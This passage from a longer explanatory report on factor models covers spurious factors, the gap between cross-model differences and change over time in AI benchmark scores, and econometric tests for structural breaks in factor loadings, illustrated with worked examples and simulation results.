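In the example of vision and algebra, the two skills at least moved in the same direction, but principal components can produce an impressive factor even from series that have nothing in common. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) studied large sets of series that each wander on their own, with no common factor. The simplest case is a random walk, which moves a random step from its previous value each period. A few components still explained nearly all the variation, and both a scree plot and the standard formulas for choosing the number of factors pointed to a small number.

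Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, give the sizes of these false components. With many unrelated random walks and many dates, the variances of the components are proportional to

1/π², 1/(2π)², 1/(3π)², ...

The sequence adds up to 1/6, so the share of component k is 6 / (π² × k²), which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Together, these three components explain 83% of the variance, even though none of them is a real factor.

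This happens because a random walk changes slowly compared with the length of the sample, so much of its variance comes from gradual movement between one end of the period and the other. The first component is half a cosine wave, which slopes smoothly from high to low. Walks that happen to rise get loadings of the opposite sign on this wave from walks that happen to fall. The component reflects how persistent each series is and is not evidence of links between them.

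The economist Harald Uhlig had run into the problem in 2009, before there was a theory to explain it, while commenting on a study that extracted factors from 245 quarterly economic series. He simulated unrelated series that were about as persistent as the real ones. Their "factors" explained a share of the variance so close to that in the real data that he first suspected a mistake in his code. The 2024 paper shows that the problem also arises with series that aren't exact random walks but return very slowly to an average.

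Unlike random walks, AI benchmark scores all go up. With 12 unrelated random walks, the loadings on the first component would all have the same sign only once in 2,048 samples, so uniformly positive loadings are evidence against random walks without drift. But separate upward trends would also give uniformly positive loadings, and they produce an even larger first component than random walks do.

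Onatski and Wang's theory is also about tables with one row per date, whereas the benchmark studies use one row per model. It applies more directly to a table of the best score on each benchmark in each quarter, which is the usual layout for a dynamic factor model.

### Differences between models and changes over time

A factor that describes the differences between models well can still poorly describe how any one developer's models improve. For example, two hypothetical developers, A and B, might each release three successive models.

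| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A2 | 42 | 50 | 46 |
| A3 | 44 | 60 | 52 |
| B1 | 65 | 81 | 73 |
| B2 | 75 | 83 | 79 |
| B3 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Across the six models, mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.93. The first component captures 97% of the variance and weights the two subjects equally, so it ranks the models as the average does. Both developers' averages rise by six points with each release, but A's gains are mostly in coding and B's are mostly in mathematics. If B switched its effort to coding and its next model scored 87 and 95, its average would again rise by six points, so the switch would not be visible in the average. If the two developers had sped up at different dates, a factor estimated from all their models would blend the two histories.

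Conversely, an analysis of only models released at the same time could miss a factor that matters a great deal over time. If every developer adopted the same new training method within a few months, all the new models would improve together, but the method would explain little of the difference among them.

There is some evidence that developers' choices affect benchmark scores in ways the general factor does not capture. Claudiness is one example. As another, Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for the general factor and model size, models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did better on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and tended to do worse on MuSR, which tests reasoning.

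Burnham proposes two explanations for the general factor. In what he calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent case and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger, though not conclusive, evidence.

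In the contingent case, a general speed-up would still be real progress on many tasks. But it would be weaker evidence about tasks outside the benchmarks, since developers might not have invested in improving performance on those.

### Checks on the general factor

Onatski and Wang advise comparing the factors estimated from levels with those estimated from changes. In the invented table, the levels correlate at 0.93, but the gains from one release to the next correlate at −1, because the developer that gains more in coding gains less in mathematics. With real data, an analyst could subtract each model's scores from its successor's and check whether unusually large gains on one benchmark accompany similarly unusual gains on others. The studies of capability benchmarks described above all used levels.

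Differencing has drawbacks. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 2.8, and the gains are usually much smaller than the gaps between the best and worst models in a table. Both models also need to have taken the same benchmarks, with neither scoring close to 0% or 100%.

Another approach is to remove the effect of release date. Zhu fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by date and analyzed the residuals. The first factor's share of the variance explained by three extracted factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

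Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment, which is more informative. It suggests that capability benchmarks share something beyond a straight-line trend over time. This need not be a single ability, because models released in the same month also differ in size and in how long they reason before answering. Zhu had training compute figures for only 58 models. For those models, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that this is because later models are also larger, so the two controls overlap. But overlap alone wouldn't obviously make the drop smaller, and with 58 models the difference may be noise.

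Date adjustment also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, so it can help show whether a common factor exists but not whether AI progress sped up.

A third option is to fit the factor within a family of related models. Small, medium and large versions released together vary in size while date and training method stay roughly fixed. Successive generations of similar size come closer to isolating change over time. Kearns describes work by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used a few shared components to predict the performance of larger models in a family. That suggests the components carry over between families as models grow, but it isn't evidence that they carry over between generations.

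Most developers have released too few generations to estimate a separate loading for each of a dozen benchmarks. A more practical test would take the loadings from the full set of models and check whether one developer's successive models deviate from their predicted scores in a consistent direction. Burnham's second component suggests that Claude models would deviate in this way.

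## How do econometricians test whether loadings have changed?

The factor estimates described so far assume that each series keeps the same loading for the whole period. Checking this directly would mean comparing every series' loading before and after a possible break, which takes at least 100 comparisons for 100 series. But a factor model whose loadings change at some date is exactly equivalent to a model with constant loadings and, usually, more factors, so econometricians can look for the break in a handful of estimated factors instead.

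### A break that looks like an extra factor

Suppose that one factor drives all the series, and that the loading of series i changes from λ_i to λ_i + δ_i after period τ:

x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it, up to period τ

x_it = (λ_i + δ_i) f_t + e_it, after period τ

Now define a second variable, g_t, which is 0 up to period τ and equals f_t afterwards. One equation then covers the whole period:

x_it = λ_i f_t + δ_i g_t + e_it

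This model has two factors, f_t and g_t, with constant loadings λ_i and δ_i. Econometricians call such factors pseudo-factors. If the original model has r factors, each may need its own g_t, so there can be up to 2r pseudo-factors.

If every loading changes in the same proportion, so that δ_i = c λ_i, the equation becomes x_it = λ_i (f_t + c g_t) + e_it. This equation has only one pseudo-factor, f_t + c g_t, and its swings after the break are 1 + c times as large.

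Suppose that an analyst has removed the trends from the three invented benchmarks in the first example, leaving quarterly deviations in points, and that there is no noise. After quarter 4, Algebra's loading falls from 2 to 1, Coding's rises from 1 to 2, and Trivia's stays at 0.5.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor f_t (unobserved) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
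| Algebra | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Coding | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Trivia | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First estimated factor | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second estimated factor | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last two rows are the factors that principal components would produce from the three benchmarks, each scaled so that its average square is 1. The first captures 90% of the variance and the second 10%. Constant loadings of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 on the first, and of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 on the second, reproduce every score in the table. There was only ever one factor, but someone who didn't know about the break might conclude that there were two, a general one and a smaller one that separated algebra from coding. The break is visible in the second estimated factor, which equals the first up to quarter 4 and is its exact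 opposite from quarter 5.

Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo (2013), in *Detecting Big Structural Breaks in Large Factor Models*, distinguish big breaks in the loadings from breaks too small to matter. A big break changes the loadings of a fixed share of the series by amounts that do not shrink as the data set grows. The Bai–Ng formula for choosing the number of factors then adds one factor for each original factor whose loadings break, provided there are enough series and dates. Small breaks, on the order of 1/√(NT) for N series and T periods (about 0.01 when both are 100), average out and leave the estimated factors nearly unaffected.

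Ignoring a big break in the loadings can make forecasts much worse. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 series driven by two factors over 200 periods, with a break halfway, and used estimated factors to forecast another variable. The forecast errors grew sharply with the size of the break when they used two estimated factors, but stayed about the same when they used four, because the extra factors accounted for the break.

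### Testing one series at a time

The test in Breitung and Eickmeier (2011), *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, takes one series at a time. The analyst estimates the factor from the whole period, then regresses the series on it and on a copy set to zero before the candidate break:

x_it = λ_i f̂_t + δ_i f̂_t × 1(t > τ) + error

The hat marks an estimate, and 1(t > τ) equals 1 after period τ and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that δ_i is zero, meaning that series i has kept its loading, and the alternative is that δ_i is not zero. For the series in the table, the regression using only the first estimated factor correctly gives a δ of −1 for Algebra, +1 for Coding and 0 for Trivia.

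Analysts can build several test statistics from this regression. A Wald statistic measures how far the estimated δ_i is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A Lagrange multiplier (LM) statistic comes from fitting the regression without the post-break copy, then measuring how much of the remaining variation the copy could explain. Breitung and Eickmeier found that the LM version performed best in their simulations. When the break date is unknown, the analyst computes the statistic at every admissible date and uses the largest, as in the test for a break in average growth.

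This approach is attractive because it gives a result for each series, but its accuracy depends on how many factors the analyst estimates. If the regression includes both estimated factors from the table, all three benchmarks have constant loadings and the test detects no break. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two true factors and a small break in the loadings on one of them. A version of the Breitung–Eickmeier test that pools all the series had high power when they estimated two factors but none when they estimated three. One of Bai and Ng's criteria for the number of factors selected three about 95% of the time.

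The test can also find a break in a series whose loading hasn't changed. Suppose that Algebra's loading rises from 2 to 3 and the other two don't change. Algebra has the largest swings, so it gets the most weight in the estimated factor, which then swings about 40% more widely after the break. Relative to this factor, Algebra's loading seems to rise by only 7%, while those of Coding and Trivia seem to fall by 29%. The example is extreme because it has only three series, and one series among a hundred would have little influence on the factor. But Chen and colleagues point out that when many loadings change, series with stable loadings can still appear to break.

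It is also unclear how to combine the results for individual series. Breitung and Eickmeier compare the share of series that fail the test with the 5% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how much that share varies when there is no break. Breitung and Eickmeier's pooled test adds up the individual statistics, but the sum has a known distribution only if the idiosyncratic components are independent across series.

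### Testing all the loadings together

The other three tests look for a break in the estimated factors. Their null hypothesis is that the loadings are constant, apart from breaks too small to matter. The alternative is that a sizable share of the loadings changed at a common date.

Chen and colleagues use an ordinary regression. The analyst chooses the number of factors with a formula such as Bai and Ng's, estimates them from the whole period, and regresses the first on the others:

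f̂_1t = c₂ f̂_2t + c₃ f̂_3t + … + error

The analyst then tests whether the coefficients change. At a date that divides the T periods into fractions π and 1 − π, the Wald statistic is

π (1 − π) × T × (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)′ Ŝ⁻¹ (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the lists of coefficients estimated before and after the date, and Ŝ measures their sampling variability. In the table, the single coefficient goes from 1 to −1. When the date is unknown, econometricians compare the largest statistic across candidate dates with Andrews's thresholds, using a parameter count one less than the number of estimated factors.

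This test needs at least two estimated factors, so it cannot be used when the formula selects only one. To have much power, it also needs more estimated factors than true ones. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with two true factors, the test had hardly any power when they estimated two and high power when they estimated more. The Breitung–Eickmeier test behaves the opposite way, so it seems sensible to try both tests with both numbers of factors. Chen and colleagues recommend the Wald version because the LM version lost power in one design when the first factor was the dependent variable, though not when the second was.

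Their results for US data were sensitive in the same way. They used 109 quarterly series from 1959 to 2006 and searched for a break between 1973 and 1992. The formulas gave estimates of two to six factors. The test detected a break around 1979–80 with five or six factors, but none with two, three or four. Stock and Watson had earlier studied the same data but considered only 1984 as a possible break date.

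Han and Inoue (2013), in *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models*, test the joint hypothesis that every loading is constant. Their procedure compares the factors' second moments, meaning the averages of their squares and cross-products, before and after each date. Let Σ₁(k) be the matrix of these averages up to period k, and Σ₂(k) the matrix for the periods after it. The statistic is

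W(k) = A(k)′ V̂⁻¹ A(k), where A(k) = √T × [Σ₁(k) − Σ₂(k)]

with the distinct entries of A(k) written as a list and V̂ an estimate of their variance. The analyst again takes the largest value over all admissible dates. With one factor there is one entry to compare, with two there are three, and with r there are r(r + 1)/2. For the table, the matrices are

Σ₁ = [1, 1; 1, 1] and Σ₂ = [1, −1; −1, 1]

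so the squares are the same in both halves and the cross-product changes sign. Unlike the regression test, this one can run with a single estimated factor, in which case it compares the factor's average square before and after the date.

The likelihood-ratio test by Bai and colleagues starts from the same two matrices but uses their determinants:

LR(k) = −k ln|Σ₁(k)| − (T − k) ln|Σ₂(k)|

For one factor, the determinant is the factor's average square. If all loadings rise by half at the midpoint of 100 periods, this average is about 0.62 before the break and 1.38 after it, and LR is 8.0. The threshold is again 8.68 if the factor is normally distributed and unrelated to its own past, so even a 50% rise in every loading would be a borderline case with 100 periods. If either condition fails, the analyst simulates a threshold from the estimated factors.

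For two factors, the determinant is the product of the two average squares minus the square of the average cross-product. In the table, it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 in both halves, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so LR is infinite. In real data, noise keeps LR finite. If there are 100 periods and the two estimated factors have a correlation of 0.9 before the break and −0.9 after it, LR is 166. With correlations of 0.99 and −0.99, LR rises to 392, whereas a simplified statistic based on the difference between the matrices, as in Han and Inoue's test, rises only from 81 to 98. The likelihood ratio is more powerful because it responds strongly when the two estimated factors are almost the same series within each half.

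Bai and colleagues classify loading changes by whether this happens:

- The pattern of loadings changes, so each part of the sample has fewer factors than the whole. The table is an example, with one factor in each half and two overall.
- A factor appears or disappears, so only one part of the sample has fewer factors than the whole.
- The old loadings are rescaled or mixed with one another, and the number of factors is the same throughout. A 50% rise in every loading is an example.

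In theory, the likelihood ratio grows faster with more data than the difference-based statistics in the first two cases, and at the same rate in the third. Bai and colleagues consider the first two cases more common in practice.

### How often the tests are right

Bai and colleagues compared their test with Han and Inoue's in simulations with 2,000 data sets for each design. The smallest data sets had 100 series and 100 periods. Every break came at the midpoint, and they used the Bai–Ng formula to choose the number of factors. The table below covers data sets with 100 series. Each cell gives the percentage of data sets in which a test indicated a break at the 5% level, first with 100 periods and then with 200. The last column is for a version of the likelihood-ratio test that also allows the factors' averages to change.

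| Change at the midpoint | Han–Inoue, Wald | Han–Inoue, LM | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 11 / 3 |
| Moderate random shift in every loading | 13 / 69 | 11 / 63 | 32 / 74 | 27 / 63 |
| Large random shift in every loading | 39 / 97 | 22 / 62 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Every loading up by half | 1 / 64 | 3 / 38 | 41 / 98 | 7 / 35 |
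| One of three factors disappears | 14 / 74 | 11 / 53 | 100 / 100 | 76 / 99 |
| Factors' averages up by half a standard deviation | 1 / 10 | 3 / 11 | 5 / 14 | 11 / 34 |

The loadings had a variance of 1, and the random shifts had a variance of 0.4 in the moderate case and 1 in the large case.

With 100 periods, Han and Inoue's tests had false-positive rates of about 1%, well below the intended 5%, and they missed most breaks. Larger breaks weren't always easier to detect. As the variance of the random shifts rose from 0.8 to 1, the Wald test's detection rate fell from 42% to 39%, possibly because a large break also inflates the variance estimate V̂. The likelihood-ratio test detected nearly every large change in the pattern of loadings, but it missed most moderate ones and more than half of the cases in which every loading rose by 50%. All the tests did much better with 200 periods.

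The bottom row matters for anyone studying growth rates, because a lasting speed-up is a change in average growth. With 100 periods, the version of the test designed to include such changes reported a break in 11% of the data sets that had one and 11% of those that had none, so it was useless at that size. With 500 periods it detected the same change 92% of the time, but few benchmark records will ever be that long.

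Chen and colleagues report smaller simulations in which their regression test was more powerful than Han and Inoue's with 50 series and 50 periods. The design had one persistent factor whose loadings all shifted by the same amount. The two tests were about equally powerful in larger samples. However, with 100 periods and an unknown break date, their Wald test produced too many false positives. They also found that false positives depended more on whether each idiosyncratic component was correlated with its own past than on whether the components were correlated with one another.

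Bai and colleagues note that the tests on all loadings also have little power if only a few of many series change, because the estimated factors barely move. Testing one series at a time would be better if, for example, a benchmark's questions had leaked.

### US employment from 2010 to 2022

Bai and colleagues applied their test to monthly employment in 84 US industries from January 2010 to April 2022, which gave them 147 periods. Six methods of choosing the number of factors split evenly between one, two and three, so the team ran the test with each number.

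Both versions of the likelihood-ratio test found a break at the 1% level and dated the end of the old regime to January 2020, whichever number of factors they used. Han and Inoue's tests also rejected constant loadings. Testing the three factors one at a time gave dates of January, February and March 2020. The first three components explained 23% of the variation in employment across industries before the break and 43% afterwards, so industries moved together much more during the pandemic.

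The agreement between the tests is reassuring but not surprising, given how sharply employment moved in early 2020. It is less clear that the loadings changed, because these tests also respond to a change in the factors' variance, as Koo, Wong and Zhong (2024) note in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*.

The test excluded the first and last 15% of the sample, so the latest possible break date was April 2020, only three months after the estimated break, even though the data ran two years past it.

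### Several breaks

To find more than one break, Bai and colleagues test the whole sample, split it at the estimated break date, and test each part separately, repeating this until no part shows a further break. In the employment data, they found one break. In simulations with two breaks, one-third and two-thirds of the way through, the likelihood-ratio test estimated the number of breaks more accurately than Han and Inoue's tests did, especially in small samples. Repeated testing increases the chance of a false positive. In their guide to this kind of sequential testing, Boldea and Hall suggest using a 1% level for each test when looking for up to five breaks, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. A stricter level reduces power, and so does splitting the sample. If a 100-period sample is split in the middle, each half has only 50 periods, fewer than any sample in Bai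 and colleagues' simulations.

### Monitoring as new data arrive

All these tests are applied to a finished sample. Barigozzi and Trapani (2017), in *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models*, developed a procedure that runs as each new period arrives. The analyst starts with a training window of m periods that contains r factors and is assumed to have no breaks. At each later date, the analyst computes the variance of component r + 1, the first that should contain only noise, over the most recent m periods. A break in the loadings creates pseudo-factors, so this variance jumps. In the noise-free table, with a four-quarter window, the second component's share of the variance would be 0% through quarter 4, then 7%, 10% and 7% over the next three quarters, and 0% again once the window lies entirely after the break. If the cause were a new factor, the share would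 stay high.

It is hard to decide how large a jump in the variance of a noise component is too large, because the variance has no known distribution from which to set a threshold. Barigozzi and Trapani avoid this problem by combining the variance with computer-generated random numbers in two rounds, which produces a series of independent values whose distribution is known when there is no break. Their procedure adds up these values' deviations from the expected average and signals a break when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary rises over time so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period stays below the chosen level.

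In simulations with 100 series, monitoring up to period 1,000 at the 5% level gave a false alarm 2% to 5% of the time. Detection depended on the length of the training window and the number of factors. With one factor and a training window of 50 periods, the procedure detected 96% of loading breaks within 50 periods. With three factors, it detected about 1% using the same window and 97% using a window of 100. For a window of 100, the typical delay was 20 periods (five years of quarterly data) with one factor and 59 periods with four.

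Barigozzi and Trapani also applied the procedure to monthly growth in 224 US industrial production indexes, starting in January 1972 with a five-year window. It raised alarms in August 1983, near the start of a long period of unusually stable growth, and in March 2008, as the financial crisis began. They warn that the procedure can raise a false alarm if the idiosyncratic components of many series become correlated with one another, even when the factors and loadings stay the same.

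## Did the factor change, or its link to the series?

The joint tests can also reject when only the factor's variance has changed, so a rejection doesn't establish that the loadings changed. Koo and colleagues point out that economists have typically found breaks in factor models around the mid-1980s, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and that the economy's volatility changed in all three periods.

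### The identification problem

In the first example, a proportional rise in every loading produced the same scores as a larger factor, and removing the trends doesn't make the two distinguishable. If scores on Algebra, Coding and Trivia all start to swing twice as widely, either the factor's swings have doubled or the loadings have gone from 2, 1 and 0.5 to 4, 2 and 1. Both explanations fit every score exactly, so a longer record or more benchmarks wouldn't help an analyst choose between them.

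In practice, the estimation method determines whether the doubling is attributed to the factor or to its loadings. If the method holds the factor's variance constant, the doubling has to appear as a change in the loadings, even if the true loadings never changed. Koo and colleagues think this is acceptable if the aim is only to find out whether anything changed.

It matters more when someone wants to explain the change, because the factor's variance depends on how the factor evolves and not on its links to the series. With a single lag, the variance is

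σ² / (1 − φ²)

where σ² is the variance of the shocks and φ is the persistence coefficient. A change in the factor's variance therefore means that the shocks became larger or smaller, or that their effects last for a different length of time.

Estimating the loadings separately before and after the break doesn't solve the problem, because each set of estimates has its own arbitrary scale. *State-Varying Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (Pelger and Xiong, 2018) makes this point about loadings that vary with a recurring state, such as the phase of the business cycle. If the analyst has good reason, from outside knowledge, to think that Trivia's loading stayed at 0.5, then the factor's swings must have doubled, but the scores alone can't confirm that the loading stayed the same.

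### The Z and W tests

Koo and colleagues divide the change in the loadings into two parts. With one factor, the new loading of series i is

λ_i2 = z λ_i1 + w_i, with z chosen so that Σ λ_i1 w_i = 0

This is a regression of the new loadings on the old ones, without a constant. The slope z scales all the old loadings equally, and the residual w_i is the remaining change for series i. Koo and colleagues treat z as a change in the factor and w_i as a change in the loadings. They reason that a change in the factor's variance affects every series in proportion to its loading, while changes in loadings are specific to individual series.

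Because the w_i must, by convention, be unrelated to the old loadings, a proportional change in the loadings counts as a change in the factor. The table applies this convention to three cases, all starting from loadings of 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Change | New loadings | z | w_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loading doubles | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Algebra and Coding trade loadings | 1, 2, 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.62, 1.19, 0.10 |
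| Only Algebra's loading rises | 3, 1, 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.24, −0.38, −0.19 |

Under this convention, a change in the loadings can look like a change in the factor. Even if the factor never changed in the last two cases, the method would report that its variance, which is multiplied by z², fell by about a third in one and nearly doubled in the other. This happens mostly because there are only three series. If 100 series had equal loadings and one loading rose by half, z would be only 1.005. But if most loadings rose by varying amounts, z would reflect the typical rise however many series there were.

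With several factors, the equation becomes Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W, where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the tables of old and new loadings. The matrix Z can stretch the factors and also mix them with one another. If Σ_F is the factors' covariance matrix before the break, the matrix afterwards is ZΣ_FZ′. The two null hypotheses are

Z test: Σ_F = ZΣ_FZ′

W test: W = 0

The Z test's null hypothesis is that the factors' variances and correlations stayed the same. The W test's null is that no series' loadings changed, apart from any change that Z accounts for.

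To run the tests, the analyst splits the data at a break date that is either known in advance or estimated by another method. The analyst then estimates the factors and loadings separately in each part, with every factor scaled to a variance of 1, and regresses the later loadings on the earlier ones to obtain Z and W. Multiplying the later factors by the estimated Z puts them on the same scale as the earlier ones. The Z statistic compares the two parts of this combined series, f̂_t:

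W_Z = A′ Ŝ⁻¹ A, where A = √T × (average of f̂_t f̂_t′ before the break − average after it)

Here A is written as a list of its distinct entries, and Ŝ estimates their variance. The statistic measures how much the factors' variances and covariances changed, relative to the uncertainty. It has nearly the same form as Han and Inoue's, but they estimate the factors from the whole sample, so a change in the pattern of loadings also affects their statistic.

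Suppose there is one factor and 100 periods, and z is 1.5 at the midpoint. The average square of f̂_t is 1 before the break and 2.25 after it, so A is −12.5. If the factor is normally distributed and unrelated to its own past, Ŝ is about 24, and the statistic is 6.4. With r factors and no change, the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with r(r + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold for one factor is therefore 3.8, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change. This threshold is too low for someone who tried many dates and kept the one with the largest Z statistic.

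The W test comes in two versions. One tests each series separately by comparing its w_i with the uncertainty in the estimate. The other tests all the series together, using the average of the w_i. If all the old loadings are equal, the condition Σ λ_i1 w_i = 0 forces this average to be zero, and the joint test can't detect anything. Koo and colleagues assume that loadings are roughly centered on zero, which they think holds for the data sets economists use. But AI capability benchmarks usually have positive loadings on the general factor, so the assumption fits them poorly and the series-by-series version would be safer.

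An analyst needs both tests because each is valid whatever the result of the other. A significant Z statistic can occur whether or not the loadings changed. Running two tests raises the chance of a false positive, so Koo and colleagues apply a standard correction. The smaller p-value must be below 2.5% to count as significant. If it is, the larger one counts as significant if it is below 5%.

### How well the tests separate the two

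Koo and colleagues simulated 200 series driven by three factors, with a break at the midpoint, and treated the break date as known. The factors were persistent and the idiosyncratic components were mildly correlated. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test indicated a change after this correction, first with 200 periods and then with 500.

| What changed | Z test | W test (joint) |
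|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 / 9 | 6 / 4 |
| Loadings only | 23 / 14 | 90 / 97 |
| Factor variances only | 100 / 100 | 11 / 10 |
| Both | 100 / 100 | 87 / 95 |

Han and Inoue's test rejected in every data set that had a break, regardless of kind. Each of the other tests responded mostly to the kind of break it was designed to detect.

The Z test has too many false positives, though. With 200 periods and changes only in the loadings, it wrongly detected a change in the factor nearly a quarter of the time. It made fewer errors when the factors were unrelated to their own past. In those simulations, when nothing had changed, its false positive rate was 10% with 200 periods and 6% with 500. The simulated factor breaks were also very large, multiplying the variances of the three factors by 6.25, 2.25 and 0.25 before any mixing. The perfect detection rate is therefore only weak evidence that the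 test would detect moderate changes.

### The US economy in 1984 and 2008

Koo and colleagues applied the tests to 124 quarterly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2019. They used an existing method to estimate two break dates: the start of 1984, near the beginning of a long period of economic stability called the Great Moderation, and the third quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. Methods for choosing the number of factors gave different answers, so they tried every number from two to six. Both tests rejected their null hypotheses at both dates in every case, and no p-value was above 0.008.

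The estimated change in the factors' total variance was much larger around 1984 than around 2008. Around 1984, it fell by between 65% and 75%, depending on the number of factors. Around 2008, the ratio of the later variance to the earlier one was between 0.89 and 1.30, and every 95% interval included 1. The Z test can reject even if the total is unchanged, because the factors' correlations may have changed or one factor's variance may have risen while another's fell. Because the test tends to reject too often, the size estimates are more useful here than the p-values.

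The result for 1984 bears on an old dispute about whether the economy became calmer in the Great Moderation because the shocks hitting it became smaller ("good luck") or because policymakers made it more stable ("good policy"). An analysis that attributes every change to the loadings rules out smaller common shocks. The Z test allows for them but can't distinguish them from other causes of a fall in the factor's variance. In the one-lag formula, the factor's variance falls by 70% if the variance of the shocks falls by 70%, but also if φ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the shocks stay the same size.

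Stock and Watson had earlier found signs of a change in the factors' dynamics, using 144 series and the same 1984 date. They rejected stable loadings at the 5% level for 41% of the series. But when they used the factors to forecast each series four quarters ahead, the coefficients on the factors changed for 72%. Those coefficients depend on how the factors evolve as well as on the loadings, so a change in the factors' dynamics would explain the difference, though Stock and Watson said they would need further analysis to confirm it.

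Koo and colleagues also found evidence that many loadings changed. Around 1984, between 51 and 72 of the 124 series failed the individual W test, depending on the number of factors. With two to four factors, fewer series failed this test than failed Breitung and Eickmeier's older test, which suggests that some of the loading breaks found by the older test were really changes in the factor's variance. That evidence is tentative, because the W test found more breaks than the older test with five or six factors. The changes in loadings seemed most important for prices, earnings, exchange rates and the balance sheets of businesses and other non-household sectors.

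### When unstable loadings do little harm

Many people who use factor models just want an estimated factor that tracks the true one, so they don't need to know which part changed. A purely proportional change causes them little trouble, because the best weights for combining the series stay the same. *Tests for principal eigenvalues and eigenvectors* (2024) similarly says that if the variances of principal components change but their weights do not, the old weights remain valid for summarizing new data.

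Changes in loadings that differ between series can also have little effect on the estimated factor, because averaging reduces them as it reduces noise. Suppose 100 series each have a loading of 1, and we estimate the factor by their average. If each loading rises or falls by 0.5 at random, the average loading typically moves by 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so the estimated factor is about 5% too large or too small. The error is also 5% if ten loadings rise by 0.5 and the rest stay the same, but it is 50% if all 100 rise by 0.5.

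Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability*, worked out how much instability principal components can tolerate while still recovering the factors as the numbers of series and periods grow. The loading changes have to be largely unrelated to the factors, and the answer depends on the type of change:

- If each loading fluctuates around a fixed value, independently across series and periods, the fluctuations need not shrink as the data set grows.
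- If each loading drifts as a random walk, independently of the others, its total drift over the sample has to shrink towards zero as the number of periods grows, but it can do so slowly.
- If many loadings shift together at one date, the number that shift can grow only as fast as √N, where N is the number of series. Going from 100 series to 400 thus doubles the number of loadings that can shift but halves their share.

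These conditions describe very large data sets and don't give exact limits for a particular one. Bates and colleagues therefore ran simulations with about as much instability as Stock and Watson had found around 1984. To simulate a one-time break with 100 series, they shifted 35% of the loadings. The factor estimates were nearly as accurate as with stable loadings, provided there were at least 100 periods and at least as many series as periods.

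The main exception was loadings that fluctuated every period, which in theory looks like the most harmless kind of instability. When the factors were also highly persistent, the estimates were poor except perhaps in large samples. When a fixed share of the loadings shifted together, more data improved the estimates only up to a point. As Bai and colleagues note, the robustness result therefore doesn't apply to the breaks that the joint tests are designed to find.

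The number of factors is much easier to get wrong than the factors themselves. The Bai–Ng formula remains reliable only if the share of loadings that shift is on the order of 1/N or 1/T, whichever is larger. According to Boldea and Hall, a standard US quarterly data set has about 245 series (N) and 270 quarters (T). As a rough guide, a common shift in about 16 loadings would be tolerable for estimating the factors, but only about one for counting them.

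In Stock and Watson's data, 41% of the series failed the test for stable loadings, yet the factors estimated from the whole period closely matched those estimated separately from the parts before and after 1984. Stock and Watson measured the match with squared canonical correlations, which equal 1 when some combination of one set of factors exactly reproduces a combination of the other. When they compared four whole-period factors with three from each part, the values were 0.92 to 1.00 before 1984 and 0.91 to 0.99 afterwards.

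They also found that forecasting worked best when they estimated the factors from the whole period and let only the forecasting coefficients change in 1984. For the years after 1984, this reduced the average squared error by about 25% compared with keeping the coefficients fixed. Also estimating the factors separately before and after 1984 then raised the error by about 7%. These figures measure how well the equations fitted past data, so they may overstate the gain for real forecasts.

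This is good evidence that the estimated factors are useful, but it doesn't settle whether the factor or the loadings changed. Suppose every loading doubles halfway through the sample while the true factor behaves as before. The estimated factor will then swing twice as widely in the second half, even though the true factor does not. Its squared correlation with the true factor is still 0.90 over the whole period and 1.00 within each half. Canonical correlations ignore scale, so they cannot reveal this error.

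### Changes in the growth rate

The tests described here compare variances and covariances after analysts remove the trends or subtract each series' average, so they are unsuitable for detecting a lasting speed-up.

Suppose a factor's average growth rises from 1 to 2 points a quarter at the midpoint of the period, while the fluctuations around the average stay the same size. Average growth over the whole period is 1.5, so growth is on average 0.5 below that in the first half and 0.5 above it in the second. Squaring these deviations removes the difference in sign, so the average square is the same in both halves and the Z test does not detect the change.

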